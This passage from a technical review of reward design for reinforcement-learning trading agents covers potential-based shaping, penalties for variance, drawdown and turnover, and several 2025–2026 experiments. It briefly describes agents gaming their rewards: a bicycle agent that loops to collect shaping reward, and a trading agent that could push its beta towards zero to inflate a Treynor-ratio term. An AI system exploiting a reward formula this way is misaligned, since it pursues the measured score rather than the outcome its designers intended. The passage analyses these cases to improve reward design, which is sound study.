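Another option is to train on uₜ and still report the Sharpe ratio. For small daily returns, uₜ is close to e − ρe²/2, where e is the return above cash. If the distribution of returns is the same every day and the agent can borrow freely, the best policy for this reward holds nearly the same mix of risky assets as the portfolio with the highest daily Sharpe ratio. ρ then mainly affects how much the agent keeps in cash or borrows, which doesn't change the ratio. If the agent can't borrow, a low ρ may push it towards riskier assets with a lower Sharpe ratio, which would reintroduce shaping bias.

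## Potential-based shaping tested in a solved trading game

Daily log returns and the exact Sharpe rewards both avoid shaping bias because their sums telescope. Potential-based shaping generalises this idea. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that adding potential-based rewards to any task doesn't change which policies are best.

Carelessly designed extra rewards can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) cites a bicycle-riding agent that Randløv and Alstrøm described in 1998. The agent received extra reward on its way towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward on every lap.

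### The theorem and its proof

The designer chooses a function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the agent's discount factor. According to the theorem, the best policies with the extra reward are exactly the best policies without it.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the proof for episodes that end. Over n steps, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

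(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)) = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so they cancel. The agent can't influence the first potential, Φ(s₀), because it has not yet acted. If the last potential is zero, shaping therefore changes every policy's expected total by the same constant and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. With γ = 1, a cyclist who rides in a loop gets zero net shaping reward over each lap.

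The requirement that the final state have zero potential is easy to overlook. In an example from Grześ, an agent can finish in a state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, or in one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards for arriving are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent picks the state with no reward whenever γ exceeds about 0.1. Removing the shaping reward from the last step does not help, because the potential of the previous state then remains in the sum. The program has to set Φ(sₙ) to zero and still apply the last shaping reward, which subtracts the previous state's potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the rule also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short. It therefore applies to a 252-day portfolio episode, which always ends at a time limit.

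The discount factor in F must also match the agent's. Suppose the agent uses γ = 0.99 but the designer adds the undiscounted difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. A policy that keeps the potential one unit higher from day 1 to day 251 then increases its discounted return by 0.92, even though the potential is zero at the end.

Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse: if the designer knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to be safe. Other kinds can be safe in a particular environment, and *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes some. The theorem also extends to potentials that change over time or depend on the agent's history. A potential can depend on the action too, but the agent must then add it back before comparing actions. Behboudian and colleagues found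 that a published method for learning such potentials from advice omitted this correction and could change the best policy.

### The running metric as a potential

The theorem gives a way to turn a sparse reward into a dense one. Suppose the agent receives the metric as a single reward at the end of the episode. If γ = 1 and Φ is the metric's value so far, the shaped reward each day is the change in the running metric. On the last day, this is the final metric minus the previous day's running value. These rewards are the daily log returns if the metric is log wealth, and the exact payments if it is the Sharpe ratio.

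If Φ is the log of wealth relative to the start and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the correct reward on every day but the last is the log return minus 1% of Φ at the end of that day. Once the portfolio has doubled, this deduction is 0.0069 a day, about 14 times a typical mean return of 0.05%. But it removes the bias in plain discounted log returns, which made the agent in the earlier example refuse a switch that would have added 0.0152 to final log wealth. With the corrected reward, the switch is worth about 8% of that gain, which is small but positive.

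A daily penalty for variance or drawdown is usually not a difference of potentials, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

### Potentials that help and potentials that don't

The theorem holds for any potential, including a useless one. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses that such results show that shaping is safe but don't show that it is beneficial.

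In principle, the ideal potential is the true value function V*, the expected future reward under the best policy. With this potential, the best action in any state has an average shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative average, so the agent can judge an action by the next reward alone.

This explains why log returns are easier to learn from than the exact Sharpe rewards, although neither has any shaping bias. If returns are independent from day to day and trading is free, the true value function for final log wealth is today's log wealth plus a fixed amount for each remaining day. Today's log wealth is then an ideal potential, apart from a term that depends only on the date. But the running Sharpe ratio after ten days is a very poor forecast of the ratio after 252. Setting it to zero for the first 20 or 60 days, as suggested earlier, changes the potential and so leaves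 the total reward unchanged.

For PPO, shaping is equivalent to correcting the critic. The one-step advantage estimate with the shaped reward is

Rₜ + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

which is the ordinary estimate for a critic that predicts V + Φ. PPO's longer estimates are weighted sums of these, so the same is true of them. A good potential gives the critic a head start, but it adds nothing once the critic predicts well.

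Shaping can fail to help even when the potential is the true value function. Müller and Kudenko tested this on a 25-by-25 grid that the agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one. The agent learned quickly and reliably when every entry in its table of estimated action values started at 0.01. When every entry started at 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. An initial value of 1 makes every untried action look better than the best one, while −1 makes the first mediocre action the agent tries look good.

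### A broker whose best strategy is known

In a real market, nobody knows the best policy, so a poor result could come from the reward or from the learning. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) avoided this problem by training PPO agents in a trading game with a known mathematical solution. The agent decides how fast to buy or sell one asset, so the task is trade execution rather than asset allocation.

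The agent plays a broker who fills orders from uninformed clients and from an informed trader, who has a private signal about where the price is heading. These orders leave the broker with a positive or negative inventory, which the broker adjusts by trading on the open market. The execution cost rises with the square of the trading speed, but trading slowly leaves the broker exposed to price moves that the informed trader can partly foresee. The final score is the broker's cash plus the value of the inventory, minus a penalty on the square of the inventory. An episode has 5,000 steps.

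Cartea, Jaimungal and Sánchez-Betancourt had already solved this game. The best trading speed is a weighted sum of five quantities: the broker's inventory, the informed trader's inventory, the price impact of past trades, the private signal and the flow of uninformed orders. The solution gives the weights at every moment, so Wong and Campajola could compare the agent's action with the best action in any state.

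### Removing luck from the reward

Wong and Campajola start from the running score, which is the score the broker would receive if the episode ended now. Its change from one step to the next is a telescoping reward. They then remove the part of each change that comes from unpredictable price movements.

For example, suppose the broker holds 3 units at a price of 100 and buys one more, paying 100 plus 0.05 in execution costs. The inventory penalty is 0.01 times the square of the inventory. The expected price rise is 0.10, but the price actually rises by 0.60:

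| Part of the score | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 0 | −100.05 | −100.05 |
| Value of inventory | 300 | 402.40 | 102.40 |
| Inventory penalty | −0.09 | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| Running score | 299.91 | 302.19 | 2.28 |

The unexpected rise of 0.50 on 4 units accounts for 2.00 of the 2.28 change, and the agent's reward is the remaining 0.28. The discarded part averages zero because the broker chooses its trade before the surprise occurs. The expected sum of the rewards therefore equals the expected final score, up to a constant, although the two can differ in any single episode. Wong and Campajola checked the step-by-step identity numerically and trained without discounting, as the telescoping sum requires.

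This removes a lot of noise, but a portfolio designer can rarely do the same. Separating luck from expected gains requires the expected return, which a simulator can supply but historical prices cannot. The method also requires the score to be a sum. Removing the surprises from daily returns before calculating a Sharpe ratio would eliminate most of the risk that the ratio measures.

### How far the agents fell short

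Wong and Campajola trained five agents with a feedforward network, which uses only the current state, and five with an LSTM, which also keeps a memory of earlier states. All ten could observe every relevant quantity. Within each group, the agents had different random starting points. Each agent trained for 4 million steps, or 800 episodes, and the researchers kept the version of it that did best on 50 validation episodes.

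The table shows how the agents then performed on new episodes. The errors are root-mean-square differences between the agents' trading speeds and the best speed. The game limits trading speed to between −100 and 100.

| Policy | Error without uninformed orders | Error with random uninformed orders | Payoff with random uninformed orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| PPO, feedforward | 5.5 | 20.4 | −7.06 |
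| PPO, LSTM | 16.3 | 31.3 | −39.19 |

Without uninformed orders, the feedforward agents came fairly close to the best policy. With random orders, they fell 7.19 short of its payoff. None of this shortfall is shaping bias, because the best policy also maximises the shaped reward. Little of it can come from a change in the market, since the same simulator produced the training and test episodes. The agents fell short mainly because PPO did not find the best policy.

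A network that could not represent the right policy would fail in the same way, so Wong and Campajola trained networks of the same design to copy the right action. The feedforward network copied it with an error of 2.3, and of 2.1 when it controlled the simulated broker itself. The LSTM copied the action almost as well, but its errors ranged from 12 to 340 when it controlled the broker. The feedforward network is therefore large enough for the game without uninformed orders. They did not run this test with uninformed orders, where PPO did worst, although the best action there is still a weighted sum of the same few quantities.

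### Four changes to the training

Wong and Campajola then changed one part of the feedforward agents' training at a time, keeping the random uninformed orders. Each comparison used five agents with the change and five without it.

| Change | Effect on average payoff | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out small corrections for the length of a step | +1.48 | −7.34 to 10.31 |
| Hide the asset's price from the agent | −1.09 | −8.56 to 6.37 |
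| Multiply every reward by 100 | −29.24 | −33.93 to −24.54 |
| Add shaping with the true value function | +1.57 | −5.00 to 8.14 |

Multiplying every reward by 100 had by far the largest effect and lowered the payoff of all five agents, even though it cannot change the ranking of policies. The likely cause is that the critic had to learn to predict numbers 100 times as large with the same learning rate. The share of the variation in future rewards that it explained fell from 93% to 42%. The policy update does not have the same problem, because the program first rescales the advantages, which cancels the factor of 100.

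Wong and Campajola calculated the true value function from the solved game and used it as the shaping potential. The average shaped reward is zero at the best trading speed and falls with the square of the distance from that speed. The agent no longer has to work out long-term consequences, because the potential already includes them. Even so, only three of the five shaped agents did better than their unshaped counterparts.

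This is weak evidence that shaping does not help. The interval reaches 8.14, more than the gap between the unshaped agents and the best policy, so the results from five pairs of agents do not rule out a large benefit. The experiment would need about 45 pairs for a gain of 1.57 to equal two standard errors.

Shaping also raised the standard deviation of the per-step reward by about 75%. Before shaping, the state and action determined each reward exactly, because the researchers had removed the randomness. The shaped reward also depends on the potential of the next state, which is partly random. Shaping changes the total over an episode only by a constant, so the total is no noisier than before, but individual rewards now mix the effect of an action with chance. The action's effect is tiny; on the last step, trading 20 units too fast lowers the reward by 0.00011 on average.

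The main advantage of using the true value function as the potential is that the immediate shaped reward is enough to identify the best action, so the agent could have trained with a discount factor of 0. Wong and Campajola instead kept the discount factor at 1 and λ at 0.99, so each action still received credit for random events over roughly the next 100 steps. A run with a discount factor of 0 would show whether this later noise was the obstacle.

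### A critic that cannot rank actions

PPO improves a policy by comparing actions, so Wong and Campajola tested whether the critic correctly ranked two nearby actions. In each of 120 states, they considered two trading speeds, one 10 units above the agent's choice and one 10 units below. They simulated the rest of the episode 32 times after each action to estimate which was better. Then they compared the result with the critic's ranking, calculated from the immediate reward and the critic's predicted value for the next state.

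The critic ranked the two actions correctly in 51.7% of the states, about the same as chance. In the 71 states where the simulations clearly separated the two actions, it was correct 49.3% of the time.

The unshaped agents' critics explained 93% of the variation in future rewards, but that figure mostly reflects how well they distinguish promising states from bad ones. Ranking two actions requires far more precision. A difference of 20 units in trading speed lasts only 0.0002 units of time and changes the inventory by 0.004, so the critic must detect a minute difference in value between two almost identical states. The slower dense reward that Sowerby and colleagues tested had a similar weakness.

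Wong and Campajola call poor ranking a plausible source of the agents' weak performance, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Their test relied on the critic after a single step, whereas PPO's estimates with λ = 0.99 also use rewards from about 100 subsequent steps. Those estimates may have ranked the actions better than the critic did, or the noise from the additional rewards may have made the ranking worse.

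Exploration is another possible cause. In the game without uninformed orders, the feedforward agents initially varied their trading speed at random with a standard deviation of about 20. With random orders, they started with a standard deviation of 1, although the orders varied by about 18. The successful and unsuccessful agents therefore differed in how much they explored as well as in how difficult their game was. Small variations also produce a very weak signal. On the last step, an agent that is 20 units away from the best speed gains only 0.00001 by moving one unit closer.

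### Less information and a better start

Wong and Campajola also hid the informed trader's inventory and signal from the agents. The feedforward agents' payoff fell to −21.68, and the LSTM agents scored −24.11, even though their memory should have helped. Past trades contained the information the agents needed, but they did not learn to use it. A program that estimated the hidden quantities from those trades and then applied the known solution scored 0.1297, almost the same as the best policy with full information.

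In the last experiment, PPO started from a good policy. The researchers froze the known solution, changed the execution cost, and trained PPO to add a correction to the frozen policy's trading speed. When they halved the cost, the frozen policy scored 0.296 and the best policy for the new cost scored 0.530. PPO raised the score to 0.302. It improved on the frozen policy in all five runs but closed only 2.2% of the gap. When the cost stayed the same or rose by half, PPO made no clear difference.

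### What carries over to portfolios

Portfolio management is easier than the broker game in one respect, because a small investor's trades affect later rewards mainly through fees, whereas the broker's inventory affects every later step. But the broker game has unlimited training data, rewards without price noise and a market that never changes, and PPO still missed the best policy by a wide margin. So even if the right policy provably maximises a portfolio reward, PPO may not find it.

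The sensitivity to scale also complicates the earlier comparisons between portfolio rewards. When daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%, a typical log return is about 0.01 in size and a typical differential Sharpe reward is about 1. Switching from log return to differential Sharpe therefore makes the reward about 100 times larger as well as changing what it measures. Unless the researchers rescaled the rewards or tuned the training separately for each, part of the difference in results may come from scale.

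## Penalties for variance, drawdown and turnover

Potential-based shaping adds terms that cancel over an episode. Many portfolio rewards add terms that don't. The designer starts with each day's return and subtracts weighted penalties for risk and trading, which gives a composite reward such as

reward = return − λ × variance − δ × drawdown − κ × turnover.

Without discounting, the agent maximises its total return over the episode minus a weighted sum of each penalty. If the investor's metric contains the same sums with the same weights, the penalties introduce no shaping bias. More often the metric is final wealth, the Sharpe ratio or maximum drawdown, which the penalised return only approximates.

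### Daily variance and final variance

*Attention-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Portfolio Optimization* (Xue and Ye, 2025) uses a typical variance penalty. Its PPO agent divides money among S&P 500 stocks and cash. Each day's reward is the log return minus a turnover penalty and λwᵀΣw, where w is the vector of portfolio weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of recent stock returns. The term wᵀΣw estimates the variance of the portfolio's return that day. Over an episode, the variance penalty totals λ times the sum of these daily estimates.

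That sum can differ greatly from the variance of the total return, which also includes twice the covariance between every pair of days. Suppose two strategies both have daily returns with a standard deviation of 1%, but successive returns have a correlation of +0.5 in the first and −0.5 in the second. In squared percent, the variances over two days are

1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3 and 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.

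The daily variances sum to 2 in both cases, so the penalty is the same for both strategies. The difference in the variability of their total returns grows with time. If half of each day's deviation from the mean carries over to the next day, with the same sign in one strategy and the opposite sign in the other, the standard deviations of the yearly totals are about 27% and 9%, respectively.

Which variance to penalize depends on how performance is judged. An investor who needs the money on a fixed date cares about the variance of the total return. The usual Sharpe ratio uses the standard deviation of daily returns and ignores correlation between days, so the daily penalty targets the same kind of risk as the ratio.

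Bisi and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, prove a bound that connects the two. Let J be the policy's average reward per step, with later steps discounted by γ. The reward volatility ν² is the average squared distance of single rewards from J, with the same discounting. If σ² is the variance of the discounted total reward, then

σ² ≤ ν²/(1 − γ)².

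Without discounting, the variance of the n-day total is at most n times the sum of the daily variances. In the two-day example this limit is 4, which the variance would reach only if the two returns were perfectly correlated.

Lowering the reward volatility therefore lowers an upper bound on the final variance, but the bound is usually far above the actual value. With γ = 0.99 and independent rewards, σ² is about 50ν², whereas the bound is 10,000ν². A policy with lower reward volatility can also have a higher final variance. If the strategy with positive correlation reduced its daily standard deviation to 0.8%, it would have the smaller penalty, but its two-day variance would be 1.92, still nearly twice that of the other strategy.

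### Why designers avoid the final variance

Penalising the final variance directly is difficult even when every probability and reward is known. In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) prove that it is NP-hard to find a policy whose total reward has at least a given mean and at most a given variance. This means that no known algorithm can solve every case in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows. They also give algorithms that work when the rewards are whole numbers of moderate size.

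A plan that is best for mean and variance can also stop being best halfway through. Suppose a fund gains or loses 10 on day 1 with equal probability. On day 2 it may take a bet that gains 4 or loses 2, also with equal probability. The bet has a mean of 1 and a variance of 9. Let the objective be the mean of the total minus 0.15 times its variance:

| Plan made before day 1 | Mean | Variance | Objective |
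|---|---|---|---|
| Never bet | 0 | 100 | −15.0 |
| Bet only after a loss | 0.5 | 94.75 | −13.7 |

Betting after a loss raises the mean and lowers the variance, because the expected gain brings the bad outcomes closer to the good ones. But once the loss has happened, the good outcomes are no longer possible, so the bet adds 1 to the mean and 9 to the variance. This changes the objective by 1 − 1.35 = −0.35. The agent therefore refuses the bet it had planned to take, a problem called time inconsistency. The Sharpe ratio of a whole episode has the same problem, as the earlier example with two plans for the last two days showed.

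A daily penalty such as Xue and Ye's avoids the inconsistency, because the charge for today's risk doesn't depend on what might have happened yesterday. The combined reward also comes close to a recognised metric. A log return already includes a deduction of about half the variance, so subtracting a further λ times the variance gives roughly

r − (½ + λ)r²

for small returns r. This matches the daily reward from the manipulation-proof measure with ρ = 1 + 2λ, so a λ of 1 corresponds to ρ = 3. A designer who reports that measure instead of final wealth would therefore have almost no shaping bias from the penalty.

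Estimating the covariance matrix introduces a different error. In Xue and Ye's data, an average of about 390 stocks were tradable each day. Unless the estimation window is much longer than 390 days, the estimated covariances are very noisy, and the penalty steers the agent towards portfolios that happen to look less risky in recent data than they are.

### Drawdown levels, increases and the maximum

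Designers also penalise drawdown in different ways. The table compares the sums of three penalties with the maximum drawdown for two wealth paths:

| Wealth path | Sum of drawdowns | Sum of squared drawdowns | Sum of increases in drawdown | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 90, 90, 90, 100 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100, 90, 100, 90, 100 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Both paths have the same maximum drawdown, but a penalty on the level of drawdown favours the second path, and a penalty on increases in drawdown favours the first.

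The sum of daily drawdowns equals the average drawdown times the number of days, so it depends on how long losses last as well as how deep they are. If a fund is 10% below its peak with 100 days left and moves into cash, the agent receives a penalty for a 10% drawdown on each of those days. The penalty stops only if the fund recovers, which discourages the agent from moving into safer assets after a loss.

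Duong and Huynh (2026), in *PPO-HRAP*, avoid this by charging only when the drawdown grows. Their agent divides money between cash and a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and they argue that a penalty on the level would keep punishing it for past market stress. But the sum of increases has little to do with drawdown. On a losing day the peak stays the same, so the drawdown grows by

(percentage loss that day) × (1 − previous day's drawdown).

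The penalty is therefore close to the sum of daily losses, although a loss adds slightly less when the fund is already below its peak. Ten successive losses of 1% produce a drawdown of 9.6% and a penalty of 0.096. If the fund instead recovers fully after each loss, its maximum drawdown is only 1%, but its penalty is 0.10.

Adding this penalty to a log return makes losses count for more than gains, by about 5% at Duong and Huynh's basic weight of 0.05. They raise the weight when the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, is above its average for the past year, up to a maximum of 0.125. At the basic weight and a daily standard deviation of 1%, the penalty lowers a fully invested agent's reward by about 0.02% a day, less than a typical mean daily return of 0.05%. With this penalty alone, staying fully invested would therefore usually still be the best policy.

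### Paying out the maximum drawdown exactly

The method of exact payments works for maximum drawdown too. Let Mₜ be the largest drawdown up to day t, and charge the agent

Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁

each day. The charge is zero unless the fund reaches a record drawdown, and the sum over the episode is the maximum drawdown. On both paths in the table, the agent pays 0.1 on the first day and nothing afterwards. The state has to include the current drawdown and the record so far, and the agent must not discount.

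If the investor's metric is log final wealth minus a multiple of maximum drawdown, combining this penalty with daily log returns introduces no shaping bias. But the agent inherits the metric's odd incentives. For example, a fund that has recovered from a 20% drawdown can lose up to 20% again without a further drawdown penalty. New maximum drawdowns are also rare, so the penalty is a sparse signal, and the critic has to learn how likely each position is to lead to one.

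### Weights, units and missing information

A penalty's effect depends on its weight and on the units of the return. In *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, Yerra and Allam (2026) train a PPO agent on 30 Nasdaq stocks, including large technology companies. The reward printed in the paper is 0.0001 times the day's change in wealth, as a share of starting wealth, minus 0.1 times the square of the drawdown. They square the drawdown so that the penalty is mild for small losses and increasingly severe for large ones.

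By this formula, a 1% gain adds 0.000001 to the reward, while one day at a 10% drawdown subtracts 0.001, enough to cancel a thousand such gains. The best policy would therefore hold almost all cash. If the program instead multiplied the change in dollars by 0.0001, a 1% gain on a $1 million fund would add 1 to the reward, and the same penalty would be negligible.

The agent's results fit the second reading better. In the test years, 2019 to 2023, its maximum drawdown was 42.5%, compared with 36.7% for an equally weighted buy-and-hold portfolio. It also earned less, 190% against 244%. Another possible cause is the agent's state, which contains cash, prices, holdings, technical indicators and news scores, but not the fund's past peak, on which the penalty depends.

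Duong and Huynh compared several penalties in the same environment, with 2020 to 2022 as the test period. They report one main run and the averages of five runs with different random seeds:

| Reward | Return, main run | Maximum drawdown, main run | Return, five runs | Maximum drawdown, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log return only | 17.6% | 34.1% | 17.8% | 34.1% |
| With variance penalty | 13.6% | 23.7% | −11.3% | 22.6% |
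| With drawdown-level penalty | 5.9% | 9.5% | 5.8% | 35.5% |
| Their full design | 27.6% | 18.5% | 27.3% | 18.8% |

The penalty on the level appears to cut the drawdown to less than a third in the main run, but it has no such effect in the five runs. The two sets of results can't both be right, because the five seeds include the one in the main run, and with a mean drawdown of 35.5% and a standard deviation of 3.2 points, none of the five runs could have had a drawdown below 29%.

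The full design performed well in both sets, but it changes more than the reward. A fixed rule based on market trends and the VIX determines 60% of the agent's position, and the learned policy determines the other 40%. The result therefore doesn't show whether penalizing increases in drawdown helped.

### Turnover and double counting

Trading costs reduce the investor's wealth, so they belong in the return. Many rewards also include a separate penalty on turnover, the total change in portfolio weights. Whether this penalty creates a bias depends on which trading costs the return already includes.

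Xue and Ye calculate the return before costs and then subtract a penalty proportional to turnover. If the penalty rate matches the real cost, the rewards add up to roughly the log of final wealth after costs. Duong and Huynh deduct a real cost of 0.1% from wealth and then subtract a further 0.15% of turnover from the reward, so their agent learns as if trading cost 0.25%. Suppose moving from cash into shares would add 0.2% to wealth before costs. The investor would gain 0.1%, but the agent's reward would be -0.05%, so it doesn't trade.

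Such double counting is easy to miss in a reward with many terms. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (Saidd, 2026) measures profit after the bid-ask spread, commission, slippage (the difference between the expected price and the price the trader gets) and overnight financing. A transaction penalty then charges for the same four items again, and an overtrading penalty adds a charge for frequent trades.

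A simulator may underestimate costs, for example by filling large orders at the quoted price when such orders may move real prices. The designer should then raise the simulated cost, so that the reported wealth includes the correction and the reward still matches the metric. An extra penalty may be a sensible alternative, but it would leave the reported wealth uncorrected.

The extra penalty also doesn't guarantee low turnover. Duong and Huynh's agent still had a turnover of 51 over the three test years, which cost it about 5% of its wealth. The learned policy could only partly control turnover, because the fixed rule moved the position whenever it detected a new market regime.

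### Eleven reward terms for currency trading

Saidd's reward has eleven terms, including a bonus for holding profitable positions and penalties for volatility, drawdown, heavy borrowing and attempts to make illegal trades. The program records the value and weighted contribution of every term at each step. A designer can add up the contributions over an episode to see how much each penalty reduced the agent's reward, which can't be determined from the weights alone. For instance, the penalty for a forced closure of the account has a weight of 2, but the program limits the total reward to between −1 and 1. If the term equals 1 when a closure happens, any weight above 1 has almost the same effect.

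To test the terms, Saidd trained agents on hourly prices of the euro against the dollar, from 2022 to the start of 2025. They used double DQN, a form of Q-learning with neural networks. Seven versions of the reward ranged from profit alone (r1) to all eleven terms (r7):

| Reward | Return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1, profit only | 27.8% | 0.41 | 10.5% | 1,593 |
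| r2 | 12.2% | 0.24 | 8.6% | 1,742 |
| r3 | 41.2% | 0.64 | 5.4% | 1,489 |
| r4 | 43.2% | 0.69 | 5.7% | 1,344 |
| r5 | 41.7% | 0.59 | 4.1% | 1,350 |
| r6 | 24.6% | 0.41 | 7.7% | 1,200 |
| r7, all terms | 57.1% | 0.77 | 2.3% | 1,157 |

The Sharpe ratios are useful only for comparing these versions, because the r7 agent's annual return of 14.8% and volatility of 4.1% imply a ratio of about 3.6, not the reported 0.77.

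Saidd concludes that the terms interact, because adding more of them sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The paper specifies the contents of only the first and last versions, so readers can't trace the changes in between to particular penalties. Each version was also trained only once, so luck may account for much of the variation.

The most informative comparison is between r1 and r7. All the results come from the training data, where the r1 agent was rewarded only for profit after costs, yet the r7 agent made twice as much profit. Shaping bias can't easily explain this, because the r1 reward closely matches profit apart from a discount factor of 0.99 per hour. The r1 agent evidently failed to find a policy that would have scored much higher on its own reward. The penalties may have made a good policy easier to find, or the r7 agent may have had a lucky run.

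Choices other than the reward had effects of similar size. The return fell to about 25% with all eleven terms and plain DQN, an older version of the algorithm. An agent with the same reward but three actions instead of ten earned 33.2%, with a maximum drawdown of 0.29%. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.43, about three times that of the r7 agent, so restricting the actions raised the ratio far more than adding ten reward terms did.

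### Four rewards for closing option positions

Wang, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski (2026), in *MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle Portfolios*, tested their penalties on new market data with several training runs. A short straddle is the sale of a call and a put on the same index with the same strike and expiry date. The seller receives a premium and keeps most of it if the index stays near the strike, but can lose far more if the index moves sharply. Their program sold straddles with about 20 trading days to expiry, and every half-hour the agent decided whether to hold each position or buy it back.

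While the agent holds a position, its reward is the change in the position's value plus or minus three terms:

- a bonus when option prices imply more volatility than the index has shown;
- a penalty based on the average of the worst 5% of recent half-hourly returns from short straddles, a measure called conditional value at risk, or CVaR;
- a penalty of 0.05 for each half-hour in the last 65 before expiry.

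When the position closes, the reward is the whole realised profit minus a charge for the spread. Value changes and profit are both fractions of the original premium.

As written, this reward counts profit roughly twice, because the earlier changes in value already add up to most of the final profit. This doesn't change how policies rank by profit, but it halves the relative weight of the penalties. The charge for the spread is also too high. It is 1.5 times the spread, but buying back at the asking price costs only half a spread more than the midpoint. The high charge discourages early exits, while the late-holding penalty discourages waiting. Over the last 65 half-hours, the late-holding penalty adds up to 3.25 premiums, which is more than the largest possible profit, even counted twice.

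Despite these large distortions on paper, the choice of reward hardly affected the results. Wang and colleagues trained five agents with each of four rewards on data from 2016 to 2023 and tested them from January 2024 to June 2026:

| Reward | Return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 35.6% ± 2.7% | 1.66 ± 0.09 | 4.00% ± 0.03% |
| Without CVaR penalty | 36.8% ± 1.1% | 1.68 ± 0.06 | 4.16% ± 0.17% |
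| Without volatility bonus | 34.3% ± 1.9% | 1.66 ± 0.07 | 3.70% ± 0.20% |
| Without either | 35.1% ± 1.2% | 1.63 ± 0.05 | 3.93% ± 0.14% |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across the five runs. The average Sharpe ratios range from 1.63 to 1.68, a smaller difference than the spread among runs with the same reward.

The agents' starting point probably explains the similarity. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained networks to imitate the most profitable exits in past data, then started the agents from these networks. Seven such networks had an average Sharpe ratio of 1.60 without any reward, while agents that started from random settings averaged −0.10. In the main experiment, both the imitation networks and the agents that started from them closed their positions about 100 half-hours before expiry on average, so the typical trade ended before the late-holding penalty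 applied.

The experiment therefore shows that the reward made little difference to agents that already had a good policy, but it provides much less evidence about agents that have to learn from the reward alone. The drawdowns moved in the expected directions. Removing the CVaR penalty raised the maximum drawdown by 0.16 percentage points, about two standard errors, and removing the bonus for holding lowered it by 0.30 points, about three standard errors. These effects suggest that the penalty and the bonus influenced risk, but they are too small to matter much to an investor.

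### Four metrics in one reward

Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, argue that a reward based on a single metric encourages reward hacking, because the agent can exploit one aspect of performance at the expense of the others. Their reward combines four:

w₁ × annual return − w₂ × downside deviation + w₃ × differential return + w₄ × Treynor ratio.

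The differential return is the average return above a benchmark, divided by beta. The Treynor ratio is the annual return above cash, divided by beta. Beta measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market.

Combining metrics can prevent some bad policies. An agent that takes huge risks for a slightly higher return will lose more from the second term than it gains from the first. But the agent can still exploit the combination, and dividing by beta gives it an easy way to do so:

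| Annual return above cash | Beta | Treynor ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| −1% | −0.02 | 0.50 |

A portfolio that loses money relative to cash can have five times the Treynor ratio of one that earns 10% more than cash. Srivastava and colleagues assume that beta stays between about 0.3 and 3 to show that their reward is bounded. But their agent can take long, short or neutral positions, so it can bring its own beta close to zero. A designer could prevent this by setting a minimum for beta in the formula.

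The timing of the reward also matters. The formula gives a single figure for a period of T days. If the agent receives it only at the end, the reward is sparse. If the figure is recalculated every day from all returns so far and given as that day's reward, early returns count repeatedly. In a 252-day episode where the daily reward is the running average of returns, the first day's return has about 1,500 times the weight of the last day's.

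A composite reward can still be hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Adding terms to the reward changes how it ranks policies, but brings the reward closer to the metric only if the metric contains those terms.

The published results don't test the claim about hacking either. On shares of the chipmaker NVIDIA, the agent's profit peaked at 42%, with a maximum drawdown of 8%. Profits from competing strategies on a commercial trading platform peaked at 38%, with drawdowns of up to 15%, but those strategies differed from the agent in every respect. A fair test would be to train the same agent on each of the four metrics separately and on the combination, then compare all five policies on every metric.

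### Preferences and regularisation

One good reply to the charge that penalties distort the goal is that they express what investors want. Few investors care only about final wealth, and Srivastava and colleagues intend their weights to represent different attitudes to risk. If an investor wants to maximize return minus twice the average drawdown, an agent that gives up some return to raise that figure is optimizing the right thing. The designer should then report the combined figure as well as the Sharpe ratio.

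Wang and colleagues came close to this when they chose their weights. They trained agents with different weights on data from 2016 to 2021, then ranked them on data from 2022 and 2023 by average profit, minus half the average loss in the worst 5% of trades, minus a small charge per trade. They stated their goal clearly in this criterion, and the reward weights were only a means of achieving it.

A weighted sum can't express every preference, though. Suppose only three policies are available:

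| Policy | Return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 5% |
| B | 7% | 12% |
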